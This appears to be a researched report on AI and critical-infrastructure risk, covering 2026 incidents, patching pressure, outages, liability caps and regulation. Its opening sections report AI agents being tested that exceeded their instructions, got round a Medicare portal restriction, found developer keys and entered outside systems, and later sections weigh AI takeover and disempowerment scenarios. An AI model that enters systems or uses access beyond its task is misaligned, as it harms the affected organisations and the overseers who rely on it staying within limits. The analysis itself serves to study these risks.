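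OpenAI's agents also exceeded their instructions on US government websites that summer. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found public information and posted it elsewhere online. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys, which give software access to data, but gathered only public information. The company disclosed both cases in September and paused training of its latest models. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) adds that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

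India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has described similar incidents in which AI agents being tested opened business records containing personal and confidential information. The organisations learned of the access only because the AI companies disclosed it, according to Business Standard. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but it is an AI company with its own specialists. A police force or a small phone company would probably be less likely to notice. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was still searching its records for other cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

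These incidents partly fit Omohundro's prediction. In the Medicare case, an agent with an ordinary research task got around a restriction. But it was looking for information to use in its answer, and the published accounts don't suggest that it sought money or tried to avoid shutdown. No public account describes an OpenAI agent redirecting payments, phone calls or emergency crews.

### Criminals with AI tools

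Criminals have used AI tools in attacks that moved money through existing payment systems. In October 2026, CERT-In described a campaign in which attackers used compromised applications and login details to make unauthorised transfers. AI tools had cut the time between breaking in and doing harm from days to a few hours. In November the agency was still receiving reports of successful attacks, including at finance companies that had already tried to fix the problem.

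On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses several AI agents to test a network's security. Its creator said he intended it only for authorised tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that criminals had used it since at least August against targets in finance, telecommunications, energy and government. In one campaign they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

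Press accounts of the same notice differ on whether attackers in another case got into more than 2,250 customer accounts at a backup service. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack "enabled access" to them, while IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says the figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. It also reports that the FBI did not name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached with the tool.

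Some of these intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. Services Australia's security staff checked their inbox for outside warnings once a day. A daily check was enough in the Medicare portal case because the agent had long since finished, but staff could easily have read a warning about an attack in progress too late for it to be useful.

In September, Google's researchers had not yet seen criminals use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, Google published its own warning, reporting one such system. It studied published security fixes, worked out which weakness each fix closed, and attacked websites that might not have installed it, with no person directing each step.

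That is a real change, but Google's evidence has gaps. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that the server that held the system also held stolen data, but that Google did not establish that the system's attacks had obtained it. Google did not say how many victims there were. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, which this report does not cover. Google also has a commercial interest, since its short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, promotes a security product. The discovery shows that criminals have automated the whole sequence, but not how often it works.

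### The pressure to patch

Software companies close security gaps by publishing patches. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a patch is public as soon as it is released but protects only those who have installed it. Many organisations install patches on a fixed schedule, after testing them. A speaker quoted by CyberScoop wants them to patch "all-of-the-time" instead.

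Testing is useful, though, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Suppose an operator has 1,000 old servers, and a patch installed without testing would stop 20 of them. Two weeks of testing would reduce that to two, but attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched servers a day, or about 14 over the two weeks. Waiting therefore disrupts about 16 servers, compared with 20 for patching at once. If AI tools triple the rate of break-ins, waiting disrupts about 43, and the operator does better to patch immediately. The numbers are made up, and the example treats a stopped server as being as bad as a hacked one. But it shows how faster attacks can lead operators to skip testing, which can cause more outages even at organisations that are never attacked.

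Operators of railways and energy systems have less choice, because they can't simply switch everything off to install an update.

Rushed security updates can cause outages, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, but it is less clear that AI-driven patching caused the run of outages in November 2026. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed them to companies and institutions patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. Senator Mark Warner said AI was finding weaknesses so quickly that organisations had to patch many systems at once. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports both statements, along with the organisations' own explanations, which give this theory little support. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Microsoft a latent defect, Apple an internal update, and the National Security Agency scheduled maintenance, and none of them mentioned an urgent security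 patch.

The air traffic failure fits part of Clayton's explanation, since a contractor was replacing old routers. But that replacement had been due since 2006, long before anyone worried about AI-assisted hacking. Clayton may have seen evidence that the companies have not published. The companies' change records would help settle the question, because they should show what each change was for and whether staff cut short the usual tests.

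### Slow adoption and AI for defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI systems will quickly gain control of important services. They distinguish progress in AI models from adoption by organisations, which have to test a system, satisfy regulators and change how their staff work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and many systems that make consequential predictions about people still use decades-old statistical methods. An AI system would also have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with more important ones. In the meantime, operators can limit its permissions and monitor it.

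Much of the evidence from these sectors supports the view that they are adopting AI slowly. Call routing still runs mostly on fixed rules, and the FAA's new AI tool only advises. But slow adoption gives less protection against an agent that comes from outside. Services Australia had not deployed OpenAI's agent, and its caution about AI did not affect whether the agent could get in. Slow replacement of old systems can even increase the risk. The Medicare portal, for example, was outdated, and the government has since arranged to replace it.

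AI can also help defenders. Hugging Face has used it this way, and OpenAI is using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, which would take people far too long. The FBI plans to use AI to analyse malicious software and decide which victims to notify first. Operators could use models to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do, although someone would still have to install the repairs. Most evidence of success comes from the companies using AI, and nobody has shown whether it helps attackers or defenders more overall.

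A defensive agent that can disconnect an infected server within seconds can also disconnect a healthy one, and a criminal who takes control of the agent gains its permissions. Sunit Parekh of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommends in Business Standard that companies give agents only the permissions their tasks require and keep people accountable for the software they deploy.

### From disruption to permanent catastrophe

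Even a successful attack on several sectors would not necessarily cause a permanent catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence of severe disruption does not establish a path to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. For that, the harm would also have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and recovery would have to become impossible, and each step needs its own evidence. Because people live in many places and under different conditions, some could adapt even to a disaster that disabled communications or finance over a wide area.

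The table applies this approach to the argument that existing automation gives an AI system ready means to act.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions and enters outside systems | Observed | The Medicare portal and Hugging Face |
| AI tools help attackers take money or data from financial firms | Observed, with people choosing the aim | The CERT-In and FBI warnings |
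| An agent takes over payments, calls or dispatch for a purpose nobody gave it | Conjecture | No public case |
| The agent's interference spreads to other sectors | Conjecture | Ordinary faults have spread this way, as at Rogers in 2022 |
| Staff cannot regain control | Conjecture | Facebook and Rogers staff lost access to their networks, but only for hours |
| The damage is permanent | Conjecture | No case |

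Getting into a system is much easier to demonstrate than using it for a complicated purpose. An agent that tried to profit from a stock exchange would need to understand the market, get past the broker's limits and move the money somewhere safe. Causing damage takes less skill, and forgotten code at Knight Capital caused a lot of it by accident.

Temporary disruption could still contribute to a catastrophe with another cause. For example, a government that wrongly blamed a rival for a payments failure might escalate a conflict between them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, hypothesize more generally that existing AI might make other dangers more likely or harder to respond to, even without reaching human-level intelligence.

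### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control of these services without any intrusion. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and police officers, and a company needs workers, so these people have some power to object. If AI takes over most of the work, they lose that power, even if every system does what its owner intended.

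CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter that summarises this argument, explains why the process could be hard to stop. Companies that don't automate may lose business to those that do, and each change makes the next one harder to resist. Suppose one bank has its staff check every loan application and takes two days to reply, while its rivals' software replies in two minutes. The bank loses customers until it automates too. After some years it may have nobody left who can assess a loan or challenge the software's decisions. Although each bank's choice was sensible, together they have removed a check on lending that the public might have wanted to keep.

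Delegation, competitive pressure and dependence already exist in all four sectors, but a permanent loss of influence is still conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to a system may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Los Angeles, for example, stopped using PredPol's crime forecasts, and the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

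Both had alternatives ready. A country would find it far harder to give up automated card payments, but it could still change the rules for the companies that run them if its regulators understood the systems well enough to know what to ask for.

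## Why the risks are overlooked

Regulators often learn what to ask only after a service has failed, even when engineers have known about the weakness for years. The FAA's old routers, for example, were due for replacement in 2006. Even careful organisations can leave such weaknesses unfixed, because failures are rare and much of the harm falls on other people.

### How little a clean record proves

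A system that has run for ten years without a serious failure looks safe. One way to test that impression is to ask how high the yearly chance of failure could be and still leave a 5% chance of ten quiet years in a row. If p is the yearly chance and each year is independent of the others:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, ten years without a failure are compatible with a failure chance of up to 26% a year, or about one failure every four years. The real chance may be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that. For long records, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

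| Trials in a row without a failure | Highest failure chance per trial, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The FAA's contractor had completed 68 router installations in a row without trouble before El Dorado, according to AVweb. Even if one in every 100 installations flooded the network, a run that long would happen about half the time.

Two days after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy cited a much longer record, saying L3Harris had done the same maintenance "thousands of times" without these problems, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. But he was counting a broad class of work. The FAA searched its network for similar routers and found about 60, so the relevant record was much closer to 68 than to thousands.

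A long trouble-free period can also contain very few tests of a system's flaws. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the flaw behind its November 2026 outage lay dormant for over three months because three conditions had to coincide to trigger it. If they coincide once every four months, a three-month period tests the flaw less than once on average.

Near misses could correct this overconfidence, but people often take them as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people steer a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through by luck took more risks than those who didn't. The failed attempt to install the El Dorado router in October 2026 was a similar warning, but it disrupted no flights, and the technician came back three weeks later.

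### Who bears the loss

A firm that fully understands a risk may still have little reason to pay for protection. For example, a safeguard might cost 0.5 million a year and prevent a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The failure would cost the firm 10 million and society as a whole, including the firm, 200 million.

| | The firm | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the service fails | 10 million | 200 million |
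| Average loss avoided each year | 0.1 million | 2 million |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Net result of buying it | Loses 0.4 million | Gains 1.5 million |

The firm would break even only if a failure cost it 50 million, so a regulator would need to add 40 million in fines or compensation. The firm would also have to believe that the regulator would collect the money.

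Cloud contracts pay much less than that. Suppliers usually compensate customers with credits against their bills, and customers often have to apply for them. In recent years the standard terms for Amazon's virtual servers and Microsoft's business email have set these amounts:

| Share of the month the service worked | Amazon credit | Microsoft credit |
|---|---|---|
| Below target (99.99% for Amazon, 99.9% for Microsoft) | 10% of the monthly fee | 25% |
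| Below 99% | 30% | 50% |
| Below 95%, or more than 36 hours down in a 30-day month | 100% | 100% |

Microsoft's email outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so the service worked for 96.7% of November. Under these terms, a business that pays $10 a month for each employee's email would get back $5 per employee, however much money it lost during the outage.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike released a faulty file in 2024, and estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of Delta's lawsuit go ahead.

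These caps have a sensible purpose. No supplier could sell a $10 service if each sale exposed it to unlimited claims. A customer such as an airline also knows better than its software supplier what a lost day would cost, and can buy insurance or a backup. But a failure often harms people who are not the supplier's customers, such as passengers and patients, and they have no say in the contract.

Customers' complaints put some pressure on suppliers to invest in resilience. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, interviews Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector. Giles describes a cycle in banking over the past three or four years. A company launches something new, spends less on resilience and has more outages until customers complain, and then it invests again. This pressure works for frequent, minor outages, but if a failure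 happens once in a century, a company may cut its resilience budget many times before anyone complains.

### Suppliers behind suppliers

Finding out which services rely on the same company can be difficult. A bank knows whom it pays for cloud computing, but it may not know which firms that supplier relies on. If the bank has 30 suppliers and each has 30 of its own, it would need to check as many as 900 further companies. The most important to find are those that serve several of the bank's suppliers, because the failure of one could disable all of those suppliers at once.

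Visitors to a website know even less about the outside software it uses. In November 2026 the security company Report URI found malicious code in Optimizely, the Los Angeles Times reported. 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC, used the tool to test versions of their web pages. Readers of those sites had probably never heard of it. An accidental fault in a shared tool like this could spread just as widely.

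A government can have trouble getting information from its own contractor. Nearly three weeks after the ground stop, Duffy told senators that he could not get L3Harris's network logs "because they own it", according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA also hadn't been able to interview the technician. L3Harris said it had given the agency full access and that officials had started reading the logs at the company's headquarters the day after the outage, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Both accounts could be true if officials could read the logs there but not copy them.

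Outsiders often learn less about outages than the companies and regulators involved. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has treated telephone companies' outage reports as confidential by default since 2004 because they could help an attacker. Gioino notes that no US agency publishes a running count of technology outages. Aviation shares information better because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, so airlines can learn from each other's accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board did something similar for a few serious hacks until the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Regulators could protect sensitive details and still publish the type of fault, the length of the outage and the services it affected.

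### Assessing one sector at a time

A backup that would benefit several sectors can look like a poor investment to each of them. If a second data link costs 8 million and would save finance, communications, emergency services and the police 3 million each, none of them gains by buying it alone, even though together they would save 12 million. Most official assessments cover a single sector, so they leave out the savings to the others.

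A 2023 presidential order gave the federal agency responsible for each critical infrastructure sector 90 days to write its first assessment of AI risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed these assessments in December 2024. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* found that every assessment listed uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks. None measured both how likely and how severe each harm would be, so the agencies could not match their remedies to the worst risks. GAO attributed much of this to guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which agreed to improve it.

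The next month President Trump revoked the order, which had also required agencies to repeat the exercise every year. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where infrastructure sectors could share information about threats to AI security. The centre would work across sectors, but it would deal with attacks, so it would not cover an ordinary router fault.

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for AI-specific stress tests and noted that the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties, although the system for doing so had been in place for more than a year. The first designations followed in July. They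 help with suppliers that banks share, but a stress test limited to finance would still not show how the same supplier's failure would affect ambulance dispatch.

### Why attacks and new technology get more attention

People fear some risks far more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic traced much of this to how much dread a hazard inspires and how new and poorly understood it seems. Unlike hostile hackers and rogue AI, a mistake during router maintenance does not score highly on either measure.

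Official guidance also leans towards attacks. In April 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA sorted AI risks to infrastructure into three groups: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or use AI. Two of the three involve an attacker, and none covers a faulty settings file that doesn't involve AI. CISA has other programmes for ordinary failures, and attacks deserve attention. Many defences also help against both. For example, a separate management network is useful whether a criminal or a technician has disabled the main one.

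### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

The failures at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan Chase happened within five days of one another. On 17 November, the day after JPMorgan's failure, Apple's online services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also failed. The public argued about hackers and AI before most of the causes were known.

Officials quickly reassured people. "It's fine," Trump told reporters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" of hostile activity (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, went beyond describing the evidence and ruled out an attack, saying, "This is not a cyberattack." Four days after the ground stop, Duffy said he still lacked clarity about its root cause.

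Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how organisations could rule out an attack when they did not know the cause. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, gave a partial answer in WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026). He said that ransomware would have locked screens and demanded payment, and that a destructive attack would have lasted longer, but that people would probably not notice espionage. These signs made some kinds of attack unlikely but did not explain what had gone wrong.

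JPMorgan's reassurance was also too broad. The bank said customers "still have access to their accounts and funds", while some reported that their cash cards didn't work, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*.

Speculation went further in the other direction. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared supplier, update or AI. Downdetector's figures allow a rough check. It normally records slightly more than one large US outage a week, meaning one company with more than 50,000 complaints in a day, and that week it recorded four. If such outages arrive independently at an average of 1.1 a week, the chance of four or more in a given week is:

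1 − e^(−1.1) × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1²/2 + 1.1³/6) ≈ 2.6%

By chance alone, a week with four or more large outages would come about once in 39 weeks. In the past year there were at least three, including Christmas week. Large outages may therefore cluster a little, perhaps because of busy seasons or shared suppliers, but four in a week is not extraordinary. Giles thought the timing was largely coincidence, and said outages had been falling since about 2022.

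Downdetector counts only complaints from the public, so it would miss an outage on a classified network, and it uses the same threshold for a bank as for a video game. The AI researcher Rohit Krishnan used a different count and found that the run of outages was probably the worst since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). The failures in an unusually bad week do not necessarily have a common cause.

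Some of the coverage was much less careful. A Fortune headline described Americans' bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". TechRadar's *Hey, you stuffing cash into your mattress* describes a friend of the writer who took the news coverage as advice to stockpile water and withdraw her money. Daily Sabah noted that a survival-kit company reported a roughly fivefold rise in online sales.

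Senator Mark Warner and Krebs more plausibly suggested that operators were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. The best evidence for this came from an outage of the NSA's classified communications network. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but the Los Angeles Times reported that Clayton told Fox News that systems had failed to restart after patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP the month before. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

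| Organisation | First explanation | What emerged later | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A technical issue | A flaw in a fix from July | None, according to the company |
| FAA | Unstable old equipment | A new router flooded the network; officials and the contractor disagree about why | None in any official account |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | An FBI official reportedly traced it to a release that day | No public evidence of any |
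| Apple | An internal update | The company gave reporters no more detail | No public evidence of any |
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | Clayton blamed PHP patches | Indirect, if Clayton is right: AI helped find the flaws |

All five failures apparently followed a change that the organisation or its contractor made to its own systems. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, suggests that the outages were probably unconnected but that the weaknesses behind them might be related. Poor control of changes would be one such weakness. Investigators could check for it by comparing how each organisation tested its change and how quickly staff could reverse it, but the companies have not published enough information to allow that.

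### The case that these risks are watched

Financial regulators are already paying attention to some of these risks. Shelby points out that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible systemic risk in April 2025. The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, applies to AI systems that support financial services just as it does to other technology, so firms already have to test them and report failures. The Bank of England has also asked banks to show how they would cope if an attack corrupted their payment data.

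Shelby objects that firms often split the problem between teams. One team checks whether an AI model is accurate and fair, while another plans for outages, and they rarely share a list of systems. A bank's model can pass every fairness check without anyone asking how the bank would manage if the model stopped working.

Successful preventive work can also look unnecessary afterwards. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so a computer could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages or interest. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting these programs. The US Department of Commerce estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. On 1 January 2000, electricity, telephones and banking worked almost normally, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

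Some evidence supports the sceptics. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. They may have been lucky, but they also benefited from repairs that large software companies had made for everyone, and some relied less on old programs. Much of the repair work was probably useful, and some was probably excessive.

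In January 2000, an uncorrected program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. It gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Because the computer kept running, nothing drew attention to the error, and staff did not discover it until May.

A period without failures after a safeguard is introduced is weak evidence about whether the safeguard was needed. If it cuts the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 1%, the chance of ten years without a failure rises from 35% to 90%. Managers who see no failures in ten years can't tell whether the safeguard prevented any, and may cut its budget because it appears to have done nothing.

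The Year 2000 problem was also easier to deal with than most infrastructure risks. Everyone knew when the failure would occur, the fault was easy to explain to ministers, and many organisations could find and correct it in their own software. A telephone company, by contrast, cannot know when unusually heavy traffic will expose a hidden flaw.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU has delayed some of the rules meant to make operators examine AI before it fails. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for AI classed as high-risk because of its use. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027, Shelby reports, and the change became law that July. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules moved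 from August 2027 to August 2028.

| Sector | Uses whose duties now start in December 2027 | Examples outside this list |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Scoring people's creditworthiness; pricing life and health insurance | Share trading; detecting card fraud |
| Communications | AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure | Routing by fixed rules |
| Emergency response | Sorting emergency calls, dispatching crews and prioritising patients | Dispatch software that only follows rules written by people |
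| Law enforcement | Face searches; judging evidence; some assessments of a person's risk of offending | Crime forecasts about places alone |

The August 2028 date matters less to these four sectors because it applies to products such as lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. It could still cover an AI safety component inside a radio.

The delay has a practical justification, since the technical standards for compliance were not ready. But it may also permanently exempt more systems. The Act generally exempts high-risk AI already in use when the duties start, unless its design later changes significantly. A lender therefore has more time to install a credit model that never has to comply. Existing systems for public authorities, such as police forces, must eventually comply, but by a later deadline.

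Other laws fill part of the gap. Banks already have to follow DORA, and telephone companies fall under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. But NIS2 exempts public law enforcement bodies, so fewer rules cover police forces until the AI Act's duties apply.
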